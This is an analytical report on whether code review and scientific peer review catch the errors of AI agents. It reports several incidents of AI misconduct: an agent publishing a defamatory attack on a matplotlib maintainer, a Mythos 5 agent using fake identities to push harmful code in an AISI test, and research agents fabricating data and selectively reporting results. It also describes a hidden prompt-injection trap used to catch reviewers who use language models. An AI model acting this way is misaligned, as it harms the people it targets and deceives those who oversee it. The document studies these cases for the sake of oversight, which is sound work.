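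The 23-point gap in merge rates may have causes other than AI review. The tools in this study only commented and never approved or refused anything. When only a machine has commented on a pull request, the project may be short of volunteers or uninterested in the change, and either would lower the chance of a merge whatever the machine wrote. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy feedback. They found that in 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, less than about a third of the comments raised a substantial problem. But they did not make the same count for merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise.

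In an earlier analysis that they cite, code authors acted on 60% of human comments, but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI tools. The tools may have made poorer comments, or authors may have felt freer to ignore a machine. Either way, adding an AI reviewer to a project leads to far fewer corrections than the number of comments suggests.

### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the same OpenClaw software as TomWikiAssist, offered a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project required a human contributor who understood the change, and this task was meant for newcomers. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing the task had taken him longer than writing the code would have, but he had left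 it for someone who could learn from it.

The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched through his past work and personal information, and it accused him of prejudice and insecurity, presenting invented details as fact. According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, the agent complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused its own 36% speed-up. A day later, after a public discussion, the agent apologised, writing that it had "crossed a line" and would read projects' guidelines more carefully. The post stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

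The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In a later post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh quotes the operator's account of a "social experiment" with very little supervision. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and recalled responding to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The instructions that set the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The operator let the agent run for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

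It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The programmer Simon Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but he also pointed out that an operator could easily prompt one to do it (Willison, 2026).

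The review protected matplotlib's code. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to merge, whoever had submitted it. They had much less control over the agent, since only a stranger could change its instructions or switch it off. Shambaugh wrote his public reply partly for future agents that might read the page, and a maintainer could do little more than that to correct them.

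Shambaugh also suffered for refusing the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post without the original discussion. The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute that included quotations from him made up by an AI tool. It withdrew the article and admitted the error. Code review depends on maintainers being willing to refuse code, and those who expect such treatment may hesitate to refuse an agent's.

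### When one contributor poses as several

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, was testing hacking ability. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and pressed a maintainer for approval using false identities it had created. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the test did not reflect ordinary use. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and had depended on human vigilance.

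Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations. In AISI's own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A maintainer therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether its contribution is harmful, because a correct answer may have little bearing on what the agent does.

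Code review relies on separate accounts belonging to separate people. Suppose a project requires two reviewers for each change, and each reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes. If they judge independently, 9% of harmful changes get past both. If the author secretly controls one of the reviewing accounts, 30% get through, but the public record shows two approvals either way. A new GitHub account normally can't merge changes into a project, so fake accounts have to persuade someone who can. Several accounts posing as users and asking for the same change can make a cautious maintainer look unreasonable.

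Ordinary AI use has already weakened the assumption, even without deceit. At crewAI, a maintainer's account commented on 220 of the 283 agent pull requests, each time stating that a group of AI agents had written the review. Of those 220 pull requests, 162 had no other outside comment. Qi and colleagues warn that their figures count such comments as third-party review, although a second person may not have read the code. With Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the agent that wrote a change and the person who merged it often share an account.

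Many of the countermeasures that projects have adopted also apply to individual accounts. Kilo Code, a coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time, but an operator with twenty accounts could have sixty open. As on Wikipedia, a banned agent can return under a new name. With the verifiable credentials that Marchal and colleagues propose, a maintainer could tell that several accounts have one owner, but only if the project refuses contributors without them.

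Such a rule would also turn away people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. PocketBase, a small database program, has already gone further and temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators. This keeps out an agent that uses twenty names, but it also keeps out the kind of newcomers for whom Shambaugh had set aside his easy task.

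## Do scientific reviewers catch the errors of AI authors?

Reviewers of a scientific paper usually judge the finished text, whereas a software project can run an AI system's code before accepting it. Many of an AI author's mistakes are in the code and data behind the paper. In the best-documented case so far, human reviewers found gaps in the argument but apparently overlooked a serious flaw in the data.

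### AI-written papers under human review

The Japanese company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, a system that proposes a research idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and writes the paper. In 2025 the company and its academic partners submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones.

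One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team had promised to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a formal decision, though they said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring one. The workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would produce about two acceptances.

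People also chose what the reviewers saw. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they picked three of about forty ideas the system produced in two batches. They ran the whole process several times for each of the three and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Nobody edited the text, code or results. The team compares this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review, but a professor's choice is also a check on quality. The experiment shows what the system could do at its best, but the team did not measure how often the system's papers would pass.

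The successful paper tested a technique meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it did not work. The reviewers asked why anyone should expect it to work, and wanted tests on other kinds of network and other tasks. The team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. With the reviewers' permission, the team published two of the three reviews, along with its own summary of all three. None of these mentions the overlap.

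An overlap of this size can make a test nearly meaningless. If 57% of the test questions had already appeared in training, a network that had memorized all of those answers and got half of the new questions right would score 78.5%, far above its 50% on new questions.

Some of the faults were visible in the paper. A figure showed one type of network clearly beating another, which contradicted the text. The paper also credited a well-known network design to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors, who published it in 1997. Its wording could mislead readers about which part of the network the technique changed, and one of the published reviews contains the misreading the team feared. That reviewer was fairly confident and gave the paper a 7. The other reviewer gave it a 6, with a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts. Nobody examined the code behind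 the workshop's other papers, so it is unclear whether human authors made fewer such mistakes.

An AI system called Carl, built by the company Autoscience Institute, appeared to do better. ICLR workshops accepted three of its four submissions, and Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know an AI system had written them. But according to *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), by its competitor Sakana AI, people had written the related work section, polished the language, and corrected citations and formatting. Sakana AI adds that the papers went to a track with lower requirements, and that the organisers accepted them after the reviewers had on average recommended rejection. If so, the reviewers did object, and the organisers overruled them because the track was meant to be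 inclusive.

An improved version of Carl later had a full-length workshop paper accepted. Autoscience told Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl [...]*, that people had changed only the paper's citations and formatting. The company's founder also said the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read.

AI-assisted papers have since reached main conferences, though people checked them first. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes one that ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted as a main talk in 2026. Human researchers had verified the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and taken responsibility for it. We can learn less from this acceptance about whether reviewers can catch an AI system's errors, because the researchers had probably removed many of them already.

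### What Agents4Science found

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference where AI systems were both authors and reviewers, provides a larger sample. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the remaining 253. The 79 highest-scoring papers also went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

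Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that human involvement improves quality. However, papers in which AI did at least half of the work at every stage made up almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%). If human involvement mattered, the difference seems to have been mainly between papers with hardly any and papers with more. Authors reported these shares themselves. *The Denario project* (2025), whose AI system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts five of the 48 accepted papers as fully AI-generated, while the organisers' percentage implies about seven.

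Human experts never saw the other 174 complete papers, so the conference can't show how many errors they would have caught. One of their reviews shows the limits of reading the text alone. An AI reviewer had called a paper "technically flawless", but the human expert noticed that it lacked a complete analysis of its three datasets. The expert could not tell whether the authors had left some experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results. The experimental records might have settled the question. The conference's website now has a place for automated audits of each paper's code beside its reviews, according to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*.

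### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines what AI research systems do before they write a paper. The study tested Agent Laboratory, a research assistant from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and the second version of The AI Scientist. Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. A hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, and the system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples. The researchers then looked for four faults.

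An author can make a method look good by choosing easy benchmarks, the standard datasets used to test it. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory each had to pick four of twenty datasets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. The AI Scientist took 18.0% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups, and 47.1% when it could also see the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

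Data leakage occurs when a program sees the test answers during training, which makes it score too well. To check for this, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers at random, so a program that had not seen them should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory looked at the test answers, but The AI Scientist still reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its twenty runs. In those runs and one other, it had made up its own data or used only part of the data provided. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its twenty runs. Its papers did not mention this, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too. By the definition of honesty used here, presenting results from made-up data as results from the real data is inventing evidence.

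An author can misuse metrics, which are ways of calculating a score, by reporting only the one that looks best. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid metrics and arranged the data so that one would give a lower score. Agent Laboratory reported only the metric listed first in the instructions, even when it gave the worse score. The AI Scientist reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. These choices were careless, but the researchers found no sign that the systems made them to flatter their results.

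**Selection after the fact** means trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the best result. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and an author tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. The highest of the five scores will be about 75% on average, purely by luck, so a reader who sees only that score will overestimate the method.

Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. Validation data is set aside for choosing between methods, so a careful researcher would ignore the test scores and make the same choice as before. Before the swap, the AI Scientist chose the best experiment 82.0% of the time and never chose the worst. After the swap, it chose the formerly best experiment 31.5% of the time and the formerly worst 49.0%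 of the time. Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% of the time after it.

The researchers then asked whether an examiner could detect these faults. For each fault, they gathered 100 projects that had it and 100 that didn't. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
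|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the projects had the fault, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper alone was therefore almost useless to the AI examiner. The study did not test human reviewers, and a specialist might notice an implausible score that it missed.

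Even with logs and code, the examiner caught 78.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault, the examiner would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound papers. Fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct, so someone would still have to investigate each one.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. But logs can be edited, as their own study shows. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so they planted examples by altering the code and adjusting the logs to match. An operator who can edit the logs could also remove the traces of a fault.

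### Newer systems

Research systems have improved since then, but later work still finds papers that look better than the research behind them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) discusses ResearchArena, a test in which the coding agents Claude, Codex and Kimi carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also covered the code and other materials showed that these scores were too high.

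When an experiment won't run, an AI agent can either admit the failure or invent something. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites analyses of logs in which agents made up placeholder data after a failure, then reported results as if the experiment had worked. A human scientist can do this too, but an agent can do it in every project that hits the same problem. A reviewer with only the finished paper would have little evidence of the fabrication, since the invented numbers can look ordinary.

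Logs have to be usable as well as available. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested AI auditors on 50 claims from its own research system and 50 from each of two others, with each claim checked against the records of the system that made it. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which are organised for auditing, and weaker auditors had the most trouble with the other systems' records. Even a strong auditor missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to find or easy to confuse with something else. The developers were testing their own product, but the result is plausible because a long, unsorted log may be of little help to a busy reviewer.

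### References that do not exist

An invented reference is much easier to detect than a leaked test set, because anyone can search for the title, but reviewers still miss many. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of these, about 1%, cited works that did not exist. Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 contained more than 50 invented references, and reviewers had rated some of these papers 8 out of 10.

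In computational linguistics, the problem grew quickly in late 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which describes the audit mentioned earlier, reports nearly 300 affected papers, half of them from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference it covered. More than 100 of those EMNLP papers were in the main programme or Findings, which publishes other accepted papers, so the problem was not confined to minor workshops.

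The numbers are smaller in computing education research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed by hand that 30 were invented. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in the field, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One typical invented reference gave a real paper's correct title and venue but listed well-known researchers who had not written it. A reviewer who recognised the title and the names could easily have believed it.

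Reviewers probably miss invented references because they check so few. Suppose a paper has 50 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer looks up five at random. The reviewer has a 19% chance of finding at least one invented reference, and three reviewers working independently have a 47% chance. A program can look up all 50. Agents4Science did this for every submission and found possible invented references in 142 of its 253 papers, although some may have been real works that the search missed. The conference posted a public notice about each flagged paper.

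These papers had human authors or co-authors who could have searched for the titles. Some communities now punish authors who don't make such checks. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output.

### When a computer can check the proof

Mathematics offers a way around some of these problems, because a program can check all of a proof written in a suitable formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The rules are the same for a professor, an amateur and an AI system, so nobody has to trust the author.

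In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Reviewers of an ordinary paper spend much of their effort checking whether the result is right. Here that had already been checked by computer, so people could focus on understanding and improving the proof.

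People still have to check that the formal statement means what it is meant to. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses this kind of subtraction may not be the one its author intended. A claim about computing time needs a sensible definition of a step. If adding or multiplying two enormous numbers counted as one step, a method could look far faster than it would be on any real computer. Reviewers also must check that the author hasn't added the conclusion as an unproved assumption, or assumed conditions that nothing can satisfy, which would make the theorem true but empty.

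Reading the statement and definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof, because they may take a page while the proof takes thousands of lines, but it requires an expert in the subject. A proof checker also can't determine whether a true theorem is interesting. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called another AI-written proof "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", a judgment based on his knowledge of what his field has been trying to prove.

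Most sciences have no checker as complete as Lean. No program can establish from a manuscript that a chemist ran an experiment or that patients in a trial took their pills. But programs can settle some narrow questions, such as whether a cited work exists or whether the same examples appear in the training and test data. Somebody could have found the 57% overlap in The AI Scientist's paper by asking for the two data files and running a simple comparison.

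### More papers than reviewers can read

Every check described so far takes someone's time, and the number of papers is rising fast. arXiv's volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards, which is a lighter task than peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that September submissions rose from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then nearly doubled in two years to 40,363 in 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

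Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait for days or weeks.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October. But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years means growing by about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month of data is not enough to tell.

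The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around arXiv's monthly submission cap by taking turns to submit, because the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let its moderators' time determine how much science can enter the record, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so two mistaken rejections can use up a productive author's allowance for the month.

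Checking is also becoming a bottleneck before peer review. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a month and its reviewers can handle 800. The backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year, when a new paper has to wait three months for review. If submissions grow by 3% a month, the backlog after a year is about 4,600.

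The journal could screen papers automatically before they reach reviewers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 papers submitted each month have a plain defect, such as invented references, and the screen catches 150 of them. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 5% of the 800 sound papers, which is 40. Reviewers then receive 810 papers a month, and the backlog after a year is only 120. But the screen would also reject 480 sound papers a year. Letting authors appeal could reverse those rejections, but appeals would take up reviewers' time again.

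A quota works best when a few authors submit a large share of the papers. Suppose 600 authors send one paper each a month and another 100 send four each. A limit of two brings the monthly total down to 800, and the backlog stops growing. But the quota doesn't distinguish good papers from bad ones. If the prolific authors save their extra papers for later, they will be holding 2,400 after a year. The quota reduces the total only if authors abandon weak papers or combine several thin ones. X avoids some of this problem by tying an AI writer's quota to its past success. The journal would also be back to 1,000 papers a month if each prolific author found a colleague to submit the other two.

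Credits for reviewing would increase capacity instead. If each paper needs three reviews, the journal needs 3,000 a month and now gets 2,400. It could require each paper's authors to review three other papers, so that reviews would increase with submissions. This fails if people rush their reviews or have a chatbot write them. If a fifth of the 3,000 reviews are too poor to use, 2,400 remain, and the backlog again grows by 200 papers a month.

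An overloaded journal may also avoid a backlog by giving each paper fewer reviews, in which case backlog figures would not reflect the overload. If 2,400 reviews are spread over 1,000 papers, for example, 400 papers can get three reviews and 600 get two. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given error, 43% of errors survive, compared with 34% when every paper gets three reviews.

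## What changes when AI systems act as reviewers?

A conference with more papers than its reviewers can handle may turn to AI systems. An AI system can advise a human reviewer on a draft review, write its own review for editors to read alongside the human ones, or replace the human reviewer. The choice affects who can catch the AI system's mistakes. A human reviewer can ignore bad advice, and an editor can compare an AI review with human ones. If AI systems write all the reviews, only the authors and the editor can object, and authors have an obvious interest in objecting.

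Conferences have tried AI advice and additional AI reviews on thousands of real submissions. The case for replacing human reviewers rests on comparisons that were not part of any real publication decision.

### AI advice for human reviewers

James Zou's team ran an experiment at the main ICLR conference in 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The team split the papers at random into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of the chosen reviews, the system could post suggestions that only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see. Reviewers knew the suggestions came from a language model and were free to ignore them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

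The system looked for vague comments, rude remarks, and questions the paper already answered. It did not propose new criticisms. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect by excluding 3,521 reviews that were chosen for feedback but got none, mostly because they were already well written. Even if nobody revised any of those, the revision rate for all reviews chosen for feedback would still have been 22.4%, more than twice the control group's rate.

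Two AI researchers then compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues picked these examples from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, while reviewers across the whole experiment adopted only 17.7%. Length may also have influenced the two judges, since the revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

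The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers chosen for feedback, perhaps because clearer criticism gave them more to answer.

Nobody measured whether the revised reviews caught more errors in the papers. A large gain seems unlikely, because the system could correct a reviewer's misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. It rarely made such corrections, and most of its suggestions were about vague wording.

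### An AI review beside the human ones

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further by adding an AI review to every paper that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that they generated all 22,977 AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were labeled as such and gave no score or recommendation.

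The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate passes. It could run code to test calculations and could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it.

In 5,834 questionnaires, authors and committee members rated individual AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. They led by the most on identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that respondents had not considered (0.61). They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22), and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). These results are compatible, since a reviewer who makes more technical objections can find more real errors and also make more mistakes.

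Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of those reviews. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly, which agrees with Zou's account of their weaknesses. Other complaints included nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of particular fields. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Because every paper received an AI review, the conference had no comparison group to show whether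 its decisions improved.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers. It found 63.9% of them, while the same kind of model with one simple instruction found 42.9%. The system found 76.4% of errors of correctness and 44.8% of errors about significance. It had caught some of the missed errors in an earlier pass but left them out of the final review. One language model planted the errors and another judged whether each review had found them. Human reviewers did not take the same test, and these figures do not measure how often the system raised false objections.

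A conference that runs its own AI reviewer can at least correct it. If authors report that the system misreads a certain kind of table, the organisers can examine its saved logs and fix the fault for every later paper. They could hardly trace and correct such errors in each of the more than 28,000 people on AAAI-26's committees.

### AI reviews in place of human ones

In October 2026, King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than expert human reviews on every measure they could construct. Their data were 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a full draft and advise its author before submission to a journal. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

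Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. In one version, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no external tools, and in another it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then chose the better review in each pair. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review beat the expert review in 132 of 134 comparisons, and that in the other two the judge changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. A separate audit checked individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts and found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments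 of human claims (15.9%).

An AI judge may simply prefer AI-written text. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the AI reviews kept their advantage both in this test and when only reviews of similar length were compared. These checks address style, but the judge could still favour the same kind of content that the reviewing model produces. If both favour a broad list of methodological points, a human review that spends two pages on one fatal flaw will lose however it is worded. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that a language model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and that nobody checked them against dimensions chosen by people.

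The editors' verdicts partly answer this objection, but the editors had not read the manuscripts. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that they therefore could not assess the reviews' scientific depth. A review can sound penetrating and still miss the paper's main problem. King and Worthington later gave the AI judge the full manuscripts, and Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the judge still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. This makes the AI judge's verdict more credible, but not the editors' verdicts.

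The audit of claims is harder to dismiss because it counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. But it measured errors in what reviewers wrote, not errors they overlooked, so a reviewer who made only safe remarks would have a perfect record.

Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had conflicting results. King and Worthington describe two from 2026. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were human, and scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. In a comparison described on the project page *CMU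 Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged every criticism separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

A newer model or the use of an AI judge might explain King and Worthington's unusually lopsided result. The quality of the human reviewers probably does not, since King and Worthington chose reviews that should have been hard to beat. Specialists who had read the rapidPeer manuscripts could help separate these explanations by judging the same pairs.

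Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally consider AI reviews worse than human ones. The AAAI-26 survey does not fit that conclusion well, but he points out that authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as journal authors usually must. He once saw an AI system raise more than 30 points about a single paper. If each reply took twenty minutes, the authors would need more than ten hours to answer them all, even the trivial ones.

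Shorter AI reviews can avoid some of this work, but they may also leave out good criticisms. CMU Paper Reviewer's developers tested their system against a rival on 78 papers. Theirs made 4.7 criticisms per paper, of which 95.5% were sound, while the rival made 18.6, of which 57.6% were sound. The rival's reviews therefore contained about eleven sound criticisms instead of four or five, but authors would also have had to deal with about eight unsound ones.

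King and Worthington did not track whether authors improved their papers or whether editors made better decisions. Their results support using AI systems to comment on drafts, but are much weaker evidence for relying on them to keep errors out of the scientific record, because nobody has yet tested which errors they would miss.

### A ban that many reviewers ignored

Many reviewers already use AI systems, whether or not their conference allows it. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, tested two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

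Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. A second experiment randomly assigned the policies to reviewers willing to follow either and also found almost no difference in scores.

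In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model anyway. The survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught, so these had all escaped detection. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed. People who admitted questionable uses often blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about the rules.

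To catch violators, the organisers added hidden instructions to each paper under the ban. People would not normally see these instructions, but a language model would read them, and they told it to put two particular phrases in its output. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer who obeyed the ban was extremely unlikely to use both. This method detected violations in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The violators included 398 people who had to review because they had submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 of their submissions without further review.

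These figures complicate the finding that policy had almost no effect on scores. The experiment compared two rules, and many people broke both. Suppose that using AI changes a reviewer's score by e points on average, and that the ban stops a share d of reviewers from using it. If the ban affects scores in no other way, the difference between the groups will be

difference = d × e

The AI-text detector Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. If this gap of about 13 percentage points reflects the difference in AI use between the groups, AI use could have a fairly large effect without it showing up. The margin of error in the second experiment allowed a difference of about 0.07 points between the groups, so the effect could be as large as 0.07/0.13, or about half a point. In the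 survey, AI use was 69 percentage points lower under the ban, which would limit the effect to about 0.1 points. The survey counts light uses that Pangram may miss, but it also includes people who chose their own policy.

Kim and colleagues are right that the ban changed behaviour, so an unenforceable rule can still be useful. Of the non-users who explained their choice, 61.7% mentioned the policy. But the ban mostly restrains people who want to obey it. If reviewers treated all their assigned papers alike, the survey and the trap results together suggest that someone who broke the ban had roughly a one-in-sixteen chance of getting caught. That chance will probably fall now that people know about the trap, which some respondents already called obsolete.

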